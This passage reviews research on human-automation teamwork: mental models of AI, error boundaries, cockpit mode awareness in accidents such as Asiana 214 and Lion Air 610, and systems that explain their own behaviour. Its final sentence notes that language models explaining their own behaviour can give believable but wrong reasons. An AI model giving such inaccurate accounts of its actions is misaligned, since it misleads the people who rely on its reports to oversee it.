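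A more promising approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers a person's goals from their actions. Researchers mostly use it to teach machines to imitate human experts. Andrews and colleagues suggest that a machine could also use the inferred goals to predict what its human partner will do next, although most tests had used simplified problems. Their review came out in April 2022, before language-model agents were in wide use. Those agents can infer a good deal about a user from a conversation, so the gap may be smaller for them than for an autopilot.

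Measuring a machine's model is difficult too. A researcher can't interview an autopilot, and a neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to a concept on a card. The most practical method is probably to ask the person and the machine the same factual questions about the task. When the review appeared, no study had collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team.

The members of a human team also adjust to each other. In a study of business simulations, Van den Bossche and colleagues found that teams whose members argued through their differences developed more similar models. A machine with fixed behaviour does not adjust to its user. If an autopilot always changes mode at a certain airspeed, only one expectation is correct, and a pilot whose model is "similar" to the autopilot has an accurate model of it. Andrews and colleagues conclude that wherever the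 machine's behaviour is fixed, the question is mostly how accurate the person's model is.

This applies only to the person's beliefs about the machine. The machine's model of the world can still be wrong, and a person who shares that model will be wrong too. Someone who has to catch the machine's errors needs an accurate understanding of the machine, including the fact that it is sometimes wrong.

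### Learning where a machine fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's error boundary as the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A person who knows this boundary can accept the AI's advice where it is right and override it where it is wrong. In the paper's experiments, people's mental models of the AI and the team's results depended on two properties of the boundary and one property of the task.

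How easily people can learn when an AI fails depends on two properties of its error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, and one property of the task. The first is parsimony, or how simply someone could describe the boundary. Suppose an AI inspects photographs of machine parts. "It fails on dark photographs" is easier to learn than "it fails on dark photographs of small parts from the second camera". The second is stochasticity, or how inconsistently the AI fails on similar cases. If it fails on every dark photograph, people can learn to check all of them, but if it fails on only some, they will sometimes override it when it is right. The task property is dimensionality, the number of features that might matter. The more there are, the harder it is to work out which of them predicts an error. A slightly less accurate AI with simple, consistent errors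 could therefore do better in a team than a more accurate one whose errors seem random.

Telling people about the errors in advance should save them from having to learn the pattern themselves. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested this with 80 people recruited online, in four groups of 20. Over 12 tasks, participants decided where to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city. Two AI agents suggested locations, and each was right half the time. Each agent also combined information about flooding and no-go areas into a single map. For half of the participants, the two agents' maps always matched, and for the other half they could conflict. Within each half, the researchers told one group how the maps could go wrong and left the other group to find out.

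When the maps matched, the briefing made no detectable difference to the quality of people's decisions. The matching maps were both wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks, so people had no correct map to use. When the maps conflicted, people without the briefing made better decisions on average, took longer and looked at more of the information than those who had it. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the unexplained conflict made people without the briefing more vigilant. They think the briefing may have given people an "illusion of understanding" at first.

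People who had the briefing worked faster and, when the maps conflicted, reported less effort and mental demand. They agreed with the agents more often, but were no better or worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. When the maps conflicted, their scores rose by about 1.0 percentage points per task, compared with about 0.6 for people without the briefing. Narayanan and Feigh see this as a sign that the benefits of an accurate model emerge over time. But only the briefed group's trend was statistically significant, and the two estimates are close enough that the real difference could be zero.

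Knowing how a machine works does not always help people catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, researchers gave 48 people different descriptions of an AI writing assistant and asked them to write a cover letter with it. The researchers made the assistant occasionally offer ungrammatical suggestions. People whose description gave them a structural model (a picture of how the system works) understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Understanding the assistant may have made them trust it more without showing them which suggestions to check.

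People can do well with an AI even if they rarely overrule it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered questions together and got 81.7% right. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and a rule that always picked the better AI for each question would have got about three quarters. So on some questions the team was right when neither AI was. But only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses, and even highly confident people kept their own answer just 38.1% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends showing people where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject area as they work, instead of giving them one summary at the start. That would be a direct way to teach people the error boundary, but the results do not show whether it works.

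Few studies have compared error patterns directly. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, notes in its abstract that little earlier research had done so, although Bansal and colleagues had proposed the idea seven years before.

### Whether similarity itself helps

Nobody seems to have shown that similarity between a person's and a machine's mental models improves team results, rather than the person having an accurate model of the machine. Andrews and colleagues found no quantitative link between human-AI shared mental models and team performance in research up to 2022. Two studies came closest. Gervits and colleagues reported in 2020 that a shared model improved performance in a virtual task involving people and robots, but the robots shared it with each other, and nobody measured the people's models. Hanna and Richards found in 2018 that people who felt they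 shared an understanding with a virtual character also did better, but the study relied on people's own ratings of that understanding.

Later work has not filled this gap. In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble and colleagues measured similarity in a simulated emergency-response task and found that its level was inconsistent in teams with AI members. According to Narayanan and Feigh, a 2024 experiment by Walsh and colleagues found that mutual understanding between a person and an AI improved performance when the person's knowledge of the task was imperfect. But understanding a partner means having an accurate model of them, which is different from thinking as they do. In Narayanan and Feigh's own experiment, the similarity that varied was between the two agents, and when the maps matched, people also lacked a correct one.

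Similarity may even do harm. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that people who work with an AI should not let their mental models become more like the AI's, because they would then rely on it too much and have less to contribute. They did not test this theoretical argument, but it fits the way crews catch a wrongly dialled altitude. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes the related point that search dogs and drones are useful to a rescue team without having to search the way a person does.

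Similarity could still be valuable for conventions, such as what to call each part of a search area or who speaks first. No such convention is more correct than another, so an experiment could vary whether a person and an adaptable machine follow the same one while keeping everything else they know constant. If they performed better when they shared a convention, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to accuracy.

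## "What is it doing now?": noticing and reading the machine's state

An accurate mental model of an autopilot helps only if the pilot knows which mode the autopilot is in. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active, what it implies for the aircraft's behaviour and which changes are coming. The system has to signal its state, and the pilot has to look at the signal, read it correctly and work out what it means for the flight. If any step fails, "what is it doing now?" goes unanswered, but the remedy depends on which step failed; a brighter display, for example, won't help a pilot who reads it and draws the wrong conclusion.

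### False and ambiguous signals

Sometimes the signal is wrong. On a cloudy night in October 2022, a Saab 340 approaching Sydney descended below the glideslope, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. According to Australian Aviation, its instruments showed it on the beam and gave no sign of a fault. In September 2025, two Airbus A380s taxiing at the same airport disturbed the beam that a Boeing 767 freighter was following. UKFSC's *Boeing 767 Glideslope Interference Incident* describes how the 767's autopilot locked on to a false glideslope and showed the crew only afterwards that it was in a degraded mode. Pilots can catch such an error only by checking the signal against something independent, such as their altitude and distance from the runway.

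A pilot can read a mode label correctly and still not know which behaviour to expect. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Sherry, Mumaw and Palmer (2000), in *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function*, found that designers had "overloaded" both the vertical navigation button and its label on the FMA, so that each covers several behaviours.

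### Where pilots look

On the Boeing displays in the 2004 report, a green box briefly surrounds the name of a mode that has just changed. Pilots still miss 30–40% of mode changes, according to the report.

*Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) summarises a common model of visual attention that may explain why. People are more likely to look at something that stands out and less likely to look if it takes effort. They also look where they expect to find information and where the information is valuable. One version of the model multiplies expectancy by value, so pilots rarely look at an instrument if they expect nothing new from it, however much it matters. The green box makes a change stand out more, but it doesn't make pilots any more likely to expect one.

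Jarvis also measured how an autopilot affects where both pilots look. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulator and flew arrivals into London Heathrow. Each pilot took a turn at flying and at monitoring, with the autopilot on and off. Jarvis then added up how long they looked at each instrument during a 375-second stretch:

| Average time spent looking (seconds) | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
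|---|---|---|
| Attitude display (pitch and bank), pilot flying | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Attitude display, pilot monitoring | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Navigation display, pilot flying | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Navigation display, pilot monitoring | 36.4 | 50.5 |

With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked at the attitude display far less. The monitoring pilot also looked at it less instead of compensating, so their combined time on it fell from about 271 seconds to 88. Jarvis concluded that the pilots in a crew may duplicate each other's weaknesses. These were normal flights with no planted problems, so the study cannot show whether the crews would have missed anything important.

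An earlier experiment did include planted problems. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published it in 2007, but Mumaw had already described the design in a talk for Boeing, *What's it doing now?* (2000). The team wanted to know whether pilots lose track of the automation because they scan their instruments poorly or because they don't know the system well enough to expect its changes.

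Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each made a flight of about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. A researcher played the second pilot. Instructions from air traffic control took the aircraft out of its most automatic modes, and the pilots had to restore them. At three points, the researchers also displayed a false mode name on the flight mode annunciator (FMA) to see whether the pilots would notice. They tracked the pilots' eyes throughout and tested their mental models of the automation afterwards.

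The pilots monitored basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the system changed modes automatically. When they did look at a mode name, they did not always think through what it meant.

During the cruise in one event, the aircraft was in a mode labelled VNAV ALT, which holds altitude and does not start the descent at the planned point. To descend on schedule, the pilots had to change to VNAV PTH. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that 4 of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing, and the remaining seven apparently never looked, so more pilots failed after looking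 at the label than without looking at it. Many were surprised when the aircraft stayed level, and did not understand why.

### Looking is not understanding

Airlines and trainers have increasingly used eye trackers to judge how well pilots monitor. Mumaw and Billman think the results can mislead them. A pilot may look at a display while thinking about a holiday or trying to understand a complicated radio message. Even a pilot who is paying attention can see what they expect to see. Before the Spanair flight 5022 accident, the crew visually checked the flaps but did not notice that the setting was wrong for take-off.

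Eye trackers can also miss things that a pilot has noticed, because peripheral vision can pick up a fast-moving speed or altitude scale, or the other pilot reaching for a control. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) studied two-pilot crews who rarely checked and called out mode changes as their procedures required. This did not seem to harm their mode awareness, so the crews must have had other ways of keeping track.

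Mumaw and Billman suggest that correct control actions may be the "gold standard" of evidence, because a pilot who takes the right action has probably completed every earlier step. When a pilot does nothing, it is harder to tell which step failed. The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT may not have registered which vertical navigation mode it was, or they may have registered it but not understood what the aircraft would do. The 747-400 team tested the pilots' knowledge to help distinguish between these two explanations.

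### Is the feedback to blame?

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the trouble with automation was poor feedback rather than too much automation. He thought automatic systems worked well in normal conditions but did not keep people informed, so the crew were unprepared when something went wrong. The autopilot that silently compensates for ice on a wing is an example. In his view, designers should make automation report on its work continuously, as a good colleague would, rather than remove it.

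The nine pilots don't fit this argument well, because they had feedback in front of them and looked at it. Some of them may have lacked knowledge. Mumaw's talk listed gaps in pilots' knowledge that researchers already knew about, especially in how the automation manages an aircraft's vertical path. Airlines expected pilots to learn more than the basic recipes on the job, where it is hard to work out the rules from the aircraft's behaviour.

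Norman could reply that a label which takes so much background knowledge to interpret is poor feedback. A display that read "will not descend" would probably have helped most of the nine, and some designers have taken a similar approach to redesigning annunciators. This is a good reply, but if every misunderstanding counts as a failure of feedback, no evidence about knowledge gaps could count against the theory.

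It seems more useful to treat feedback and knowledge as partial substitutes, because the less a display shows about a mode's consequences, the more the pilot has to know. The 747-400 study found that poor visibility of the system's workings and gaps in pilots' understanding both contributed to the failures. Jarvis's results also suggest that the amount of automation matters in its own right, because switching on the autopilot changed where pilots looked even though the displays stayed the same.

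### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The captain who was flying had almost 9,700 hours of experience but only about 33 in the 777. He was training under an instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The weather was clear, but the airport's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent without it.

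The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster. Less than a minute earlier, he had dialled in 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the autothrottle went into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where they are.

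The system that controlled the airspeed had changed several times during the approach, as the account by Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, makes clear:

| Stage of the approach | Autopilot mode | Autothrottle mode | What controlled airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending through 6,300 feet | Flight level change | HOLD | Autopilot, by raising or lowering the nose |
| From about 12 nautical miles out | Vertical speed | Speed | Autothrottle, by changing thrust |
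| Pilot selects flight level change again | Flight level change | Thrust | Autopilot, by raising the nose |
| Pilot disconnects autopilot and pulls levers to idle | Off | HOLD | Only the pilots |

The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, according to an article in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2014). In a talk reported in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), one of the investigators noted that the annunciation of the change lasted ten seconds. None of the three pilots noticed it. The pilot flying had not announced that he was selecting flight level change, and the instructor was busy with the flaps.

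The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would keep the aircraft at its selected speed. He also counted on a protective feature that adds thrust when an aircraft gets too slow. Informa Markets notes that this feature works when the autothrottle is disconnected but not when it is connected and in HOLD. A ground instructor had warned his class about this exception. FlightGlobal reported that the pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained the speed.

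It is hard to know whether seeing the word HOLD would have helped him. The word describes what the autothrottle is doing with the levers, so the pilot has to work out whether anything is controlling the speed. Earlier in the same approach, the FMA had shown HOLD while the autopilot was controlling the speed. A pilot who believed that the autothrottle always guarded against low speed could have read the word and carried on.

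The crew came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. They switched the flight directors, which drive the steering bars, off and on again, but never had both off at the same moment. If they had, the autothrottle would have gone back to speed mode and held 137 knots, the correct approach speed. *Operational Factors*, a presentation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), notes that Boeing's 777 crew manuals did not mention this use of the switches.

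At 500 feet, the engines were idling and the airspeed was falling, but at that moment it was exactly the target of 137 knots, so a quick glance would have been reassuring. Once the speed was too low, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice and the pilot flying took at least 24. A low-speed alert went off at 120 knots, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, where a crew has more height to recover. By the time the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft was no longer able to.

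NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) names four failings as the probable cause of the crash: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately, and they abandoned the landing too late. The contributing factors include fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described inadequately. Asiana accepted that its pilots were partly responsible but called the warning that speed control had stopped "inadequate" (AIN, 2014).

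This accident supports both sides of the argument about feedback. The pilot had received a warning in class and still misunderstood the system, which suggests that training alone is a weak defence. But Asiana's policy was to use automation as fully as possible, and the NTSB thought that with more practice at manual flying the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. That supports the view that too much reliance on automation was part of the problem, and that better feedback would not entirely solve it.

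### The Perth approach

No one in the Asiana cockpit read the critical mode. In a more recent incident near Perth, Western Australia, the captain read the mode correctly but still could not explain what the aircraft was doing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Descent below minimum sector altitude, ground proximity alert and unstable approach* (November 2026) reconstructs the flight in detail.

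On the night of 13 August 2025, a Cessna 560 carrying a patient was descending on autopilot. The controller had cleared it to descend to 3,000 feet and then follow the glideslope to the runway. Before it levelled off, the captain changed the altitude selector to 300 feet, roughly the height at which the crew would have to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway. The crew's procedures did not allow this on an approach with a glideslope, but required a similar step on simpler approaches. The crew had mostly been flying those in recent months, and the ATSB thought habit might explain the mistake.

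Thirteen seconds later, the aircraft passed through 3,000 feet and kept going. The first officer, who was flying, asked why it had not levelled off. The captain replied that it was below the glideslope and in pitch mode, then asked why it was still descending. The first officer didn't know. In pitch mode, the autopilot holds the nose at the angle it had when the previous vertical mode disengaged, so a descending aircraft generally keeps descending. The selector was no longer set to stop it at 3,000 feet. The crew had both facts available but did not connect them.

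The captain told the first officer to select vertical speed mode. A lighting fault had left a neighbouring button dark, so the row looked different at night. Neither pilot could find the right button. While they searched, the autopilot disconnected with a tone and a one-second light. The aircraft rolled left and descended at 2,000 feet per minute, and neither pilot remembered the first ground-proximity alert.

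The captain then switched the autopilot back on and said so. The first officer, whose headset microphone had started to malfunction, did not recall hearing this and went on trying to fly by hand. For 18 seconds, until the autopilot disconnected again, the two pilots acted on different beliefs about whether it was on. The captain took control about 500 feet above the ground, and the crew eventually landed safely.

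Expectation also affected the air traffic controller. A low-altitude warning appeared on the controller's screen, in an area where false warnings had been common. The controller silenced it, judging that the aircraft was above the minimum safe altitude of 2,700 feet, although the screen showed it at 2,100. The controller did not warn the crew until 35 seconds after the alert. Engineers had fixed the false warnings two months earlier, but the controller didn't know that.

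### What an accident report can establish

Accident reports are most reliable when they describe the machine. Flight recorders preserve much of what it did, and investigators can check how its modes work by testing the same equipment. It is therefore reasonable to believe the NTSB's claim that switching off both flight directors would have restored speed control on flight 214. The evidence can still be incomplete. The Perth investigators had cockpit video with sound, but the aircraft had overwritten its voice recorder before anyone reported the incident, and they could not determine why pitch mode came on.

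Claims about the crew's attention are weaker. Jarvis objects to phrases like "insufficient monitoring of airspeed indications", wording that also appears in the NTSB's report on flight 214. Investigators rarely know where the pilots were looking. They infer inadequate monitoring from the fact that the crew missed something that turned out to matter, and they assume that a crew could have monitored well enough to catch it. The Asiana pilots survived and could describe what they had believed, which makes the NTSB's account of their mental models stronger than its account of their attention.

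Another difficulty is that investigators start with flights that went wrong. The NTSB listed the crew's late decision to abandon the landing as part of the probable cause, but it also cited industry statistics showing that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing. Continuing may well be dangerous, but it doesn't distinguish this crew from most others.

Data from ordinary flights can help correct for this. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that British investigators examined more than 2,300 flights after an earlier incident. In 2.5% of them, or nearly 60, an autothrottle warning had lasted over nine seconds, which suggested that the pilots hadn't noticed it. Some flights also include successes that rarely attract attention. According to Code7700, a pilot's personal website, an autothrottle fault that preceded the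 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines 737 had occurred on two of the aircraft's flights in the previous 48 hours, and both crews caught it.

A report can therefore show how a confusion led to one accident, and sometimes which change would have prevented it, but not how often the same confusion ends harmlessly or how much each contributing factor added to the risk. Experiments can provide some of this information. In the 747-400 simulator, 16 of 20 working airline pilots failed to correct a mode that would stop their aircraft from descending, so the Asiana crew were probably not unusual in losing track of their aircraft's mode.

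## "Why is it doing that?": explaining the machine's behaviour

During the approach to Perth, the captain could name the autopilot's mode but still had to ask why the aircraft was descending. The captain could have been asking what pitch mode does, why the aircraft had not levelled off at 3,000 feet, or what had put the autopilot into pitch mode. A pilot has to look in a different place for each answer.

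### Kinds of "why"

The Boeing 737-300's automatic switch out of vertical speed mode shows how the requests differ:

| What the pilot may be asking | Answer | Where the pilot can find it |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the change? | The airspeed was going out of range | Airspeed display, if the pilot looks in time |
| What rule links the trigger to the change? | If the selected rate of climb or descent drives the speed out of range, the autopilot switches to level change mode | Manuals and training |
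| What is the change for? | Keeping the aircraft within safe limits | Manuals and training |
| Why didn't it keep the rate I selected? | That rate would have taken the speed past its limit | Nowhere; the pilot has to work it out |

The FMA adds only the name of the new mode. A pilot can work out the reason for the change from that name and the airspeed, but only if they know the rule that connects the two.

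Researchers who study software have drawn up longer lists of questions. Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected questions that people asked about context-aware applications, which respond to circumstances they sense, and sorted them into types that include inputs, outputs, "why?", "why not?", "how?", "what if?" and how certain the system is. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) adapted the idea to machine learning, with a question bank in nine categories: the data a system learned from, its output, its performance, its overall logic, why it gave a result, why it didn't give another, what would happen if something changed, what would have to change to get a different result, and what could change without affecting it.

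Of the items on these lists, a cockpit covers inputs and outputs best. It displays speeds, altitudes, targets and modes, and some aircraft warn the crew when two sensors disagree. The manuals describe the overall logic. An ordinary mode display gives the crew almost no information for answering "why not?" questions.

An explanation that doesn't say why a system did one thing instead of another leaves a serious gap, because surprised people tend to ask that. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 people who designed AI products at IBM, and the designers often ranked "why" and "why not" as their users' top questions. Users mostly asked them after an unexpected result, when they wanted to know why the system hadn't done what they expected. One designer described a program that gave an item's boot cut as the reason for its sales forecast. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have changed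 the forecast, and the explanation didn't cover it.

A system's behaviour is hard to explain partly because the system often has no record of what the user expected. A mode control panel, for example, stores the altitude the pilot dialled but not the one the pilot intended. The interviews by Liao and colleagues are indirect evidence about users, because they were with designers at one company. They are even less direct evidence about pilots, because most of the products supported analysis and decisions at a desk.

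### What pilots can explain

If the displays leave out the rule, pilots have to recall it. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested how well they can. They gave 202 airline pilots short written accounts of events in which automation that was working properly had surprised a crew, and asked for as many explanations as the pilots could think of. They discarded 24 forms as too incomplete or unclear, leaving 178. The forms came in two versions that shared only the take-off event, so 178 pilots explained that event and 89 explained each of the others.

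| Event | What the aircraft did | Main reason | All explanations acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer intercept | Flew through the radio beam that lines it up with the runway, then tried to rejoin from the other side | It met the beam too steeply, too fast or too close in for the turn the autopilot could make | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| Altitude capture | Kept climbing after the pilot dialled a lower altitude | The autopilot had begun to capture the old altitude and was not responding to new entries | 49.4% | 41.6% |
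| Take-off | Flew straight ahead although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot does not release the take-off track until a certain height | 48.3% | 32.0% |
| Runway change | Held its heading and did not join the approach to the new runway | The change had left a gap in the stored route | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| Vertical navigation | Missed altitude restrictions that the pilot had programmed correctly | Meeting them depends on the aircraft's position, height and speed | 21.3% | 60.7% |

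The remaining pilots gave a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable explanations. (The study's abstract gives the range of success as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots in its results, not percentages.)

Mauro and colleagues accepted two grades of answer. A "complete" explanation connected the circumstances to what the aircraft did, while a "correct" one named an accurate cause without saying how it produced the behaviour. A pilot could therefore get credit for knowing the trigger but not the rule. The published figures combine the two grades, so fewer pilots may have known the rules than the table indicates.

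The localizer event was much easier to explain because pilots can draw on their own experience of flying. Mauro and colleagues point out that a pilot flying by hand will also overshoot the beam after approaching it too fast and at too sharp an angle, unless they start the turn early or bank more steeply than usual.

The take-off and altitude events have no such counterpart. A pilot flying by hand can turn soon after take-off and respond to a new altitude at any time. That experience gives the pilot no reason to expect an autopilot to fail to do either, so the pilot has to remember that its logic can prevent them. In most aircraft, the cockpit doesn't display the height at which the autopilot will release the take-off track, and the pilots can't adjust that height.

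The two hardest events depend on data and calculations inside the flight management computer that the pilots cannot see. A runway change may leave a gap in the stored route, and the computer may then keep the aircraft on its last heading. This doesn't happen if the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, so a pilot who has changed runways several times without trouble could easily have learned the wrong rule.

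The hand-flying explanation is plausible, but five events are too few to establish it. The two hardest events had no counterpart in hand-flying, but they also relied on hidden data and a different set of controls, and any of these could have made them difficult. The events did not necessarily match the aircraft the pilots were flying at the time, which may have lowered some scores. On the other hand, the pilots could take their time over each event, which a crew in flight usually can't do.

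The pilots had between 205 and 20,500 flight hours, but their hours did not detectably predict who could explain the events. Nor did years of flying, rank, time in automated aircraft or the source of their automation training. Captains rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did, but were no better at explaining it. Pilots who found the system predictable tended to give better explanations. On the vertical navigation event, pilots who thought the system more complex also did better, perhaps because they had learned enough to know how much it was doing.

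Mauro and colleagues argue that airlines rely too heavily on teaching procedures. They want pilots to learn four things about every mode: what it controls, which aircraft data it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches them or fails to. This is much less than an engineer knows, but it would answer most "why" questions about a mode. The study did not test whether such training improves pilots' explanations.

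### The missing rule in the 737 MAX

The same four headings fit MCAS, the system that repeatedly pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). MCAS was its way of countering that tendency. The US NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

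- **What it controlled:** the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail that pilots use to "trim" the aircraft, or relieve the force they have to hold on the control column.
- **What data it used:** mainly the angle of attack. It acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted.
- **What target it pursued:** an angle of attack below a threshold that varied with speed.
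- **What it did next:** once the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back. If a pilot trimmed against it and the reading stayed high, it pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

The head of Indonesia's investigation said that neither the Lion Air pilots' flight manual nor their training had included MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

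The left angle-of-attack sensor on flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and kept going. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain had the flaps extended again, and the automatic nose-down movements stopped for almost two minutes. Then the flaps went up again and the movements returned. The published cockpit transcript contains no discussion of the second retraction. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out.

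Someone who knew the rule could almost have diagnosed the behaviour from those two minutes. The pilots had seen the trigger and its effect but had no reason to connect them.

Pulling on the control column could not have helped the pilots find the connection. Pulling back normally triggers a switch that stops the trim motor, but Boeing's design disabled that switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. A designer who knows which system is driving the motor can predict the result, but Barshi and colleagues point out that a pilot who doesn't know sees the same action sometimes work and sometimes fail. They suggest that comparing a formal model of the machine with a model of what its user knows could reveal such conflicts before an aircraft enters service.

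The cockpit also lacked a message about the faulty input. Boeing's certified design included a warning, AOA DISAGREE, for when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but the installed software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, concludes that the missing message contributed to an engineer's failure to find the fault before the flight. The message might have helped the pilots less, because it identifies a suspect input, and a pilot who has never heard of MCAS can't work out from that why the nose keeps dropping.

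The crew had other problems besides the lack of an explanation. The captain countered MCAS successfully many times without knowing that it existed. KNKT attributes the difference between the two pilots partly to training and experience, and the first officer's records already mentioned difficulty handling the aircraft. Air traffic control also gave the crew eight heading instructions after they reported a flight control problem. Knowing about MCAS would have given them a better chance of recognising the fault, but they would still have had to act on that knowledge in a very busy cockpit.

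### Letting the machine give the reason

A machine could explain its behaviour when it acts, so that its operator doesn't have to remember the explanation. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tried this with 64 university students in a driving simulator. The car braked automatically when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker appeared in the road. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard no message.

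The researchers measured six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only the number of times the car went over the edge of the road differed significantly between the groups. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("Car is braking") did this most, an average of 2.81 times. Those who heard both the action and the reason did it least, at 1.06. Drivers who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") did better than those who heard only the action, but apparently no better than those who heard neither.

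Koo and colleagues suspect that hearing "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car and so steer carelessly. That is a guess, since the experiment did not measure how responsible drivers felt. The finding about road edges also needs to be replicated, because it was the only significant result among six measures. Drivers liked hearing the reason on its own best. Those who heard both messages felt worst, even though they drove most safely. The researchers blame this on the extra mental effort of taking in two pieces of information at once.

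Treating this as a test of explanations has another problem. "Obstacle ahead" is a reason for braking, but it is also a warning about the road, and a driver could use it without thinking about the car at all. The message gives the trigger for braking but not the rule behind it, so it would not help a driver whose car had braked for a shadow.

The timing of an explanation may matter as well as its content. Lionel Robert, who studied autonomous cars' explanations at the University of Michigan, told DBusiness that explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted (*Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*). Pilots usually ask "why?" after the aircraft has acted. However, Robert's result concerns trust, and a late explanation might still help someone understand the machine.

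Operators of a remote robot may depend almost entirely on what it reports. The operator of an underwater vehicle sees only a moving symbol on a screen, and contact with the vehicle is often poor. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) adds explanations to MIRIAM, a chat assistant for people who supervise such vehicles. An expert watched recordings of missions and explained aloud why the vehicles were behaving as they were. The team turned these remarks into a tree of possible reasons. When an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upwards, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission so far and lists the reasons that fit, with a level of confidence for each. For example, the vehicle might be coming up for a satellite position fix or moving to a safer depth.

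MIRIAM could also answer "why not?" questions, such as why a vehicle was not heading for a particular target. The researchers included both kinds of question because of *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009), which reported an experiment with over 200 participants. There, explaining why a system had acted improved both understanding and trust, while explaining why it had not done something else improved only understanding.

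To find the best style, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues showed videos of three missions to 21 people who worked with underwater vehicles, seven for each version of the assistant. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the explanations had increased their understanding:

| Version of MIRIAM | How the vehicles work | What the vehicles were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 |
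| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Several brief reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 |

Several brief reasons did significantly better than either alternative. The participants already knew a lot about underwater vehicles, so the extra detail may have been a burden. An earlier study had found that full and detailed explanations worked best for song recommendations, whose users needed no special knowledge. Giving a single reason made the assistant seem to change its mind in one mission, when the most likely reason changed as more data arrived.

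Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) later wrote in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* that the explanations in this experiment "marginally improved" operators' mental models. The experiment can't show even that, because every group received explanations, which left no comparison group. The ratings also record whether people felt that they understood, which can differ from whether they did, as Mauro's captains illustrate.

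The reasons also came from an expert's interpretation of the vehicles, not from their software. The method can therefore work with almost any machine, including one whose workings nobody can read directly. But if the expert's interpretation is wrong, MIRIAM will give a clear and believable reason that has nothing to do with what the vehicle is doing. Language models that explain their own behaviour can mislead people in a similar way.

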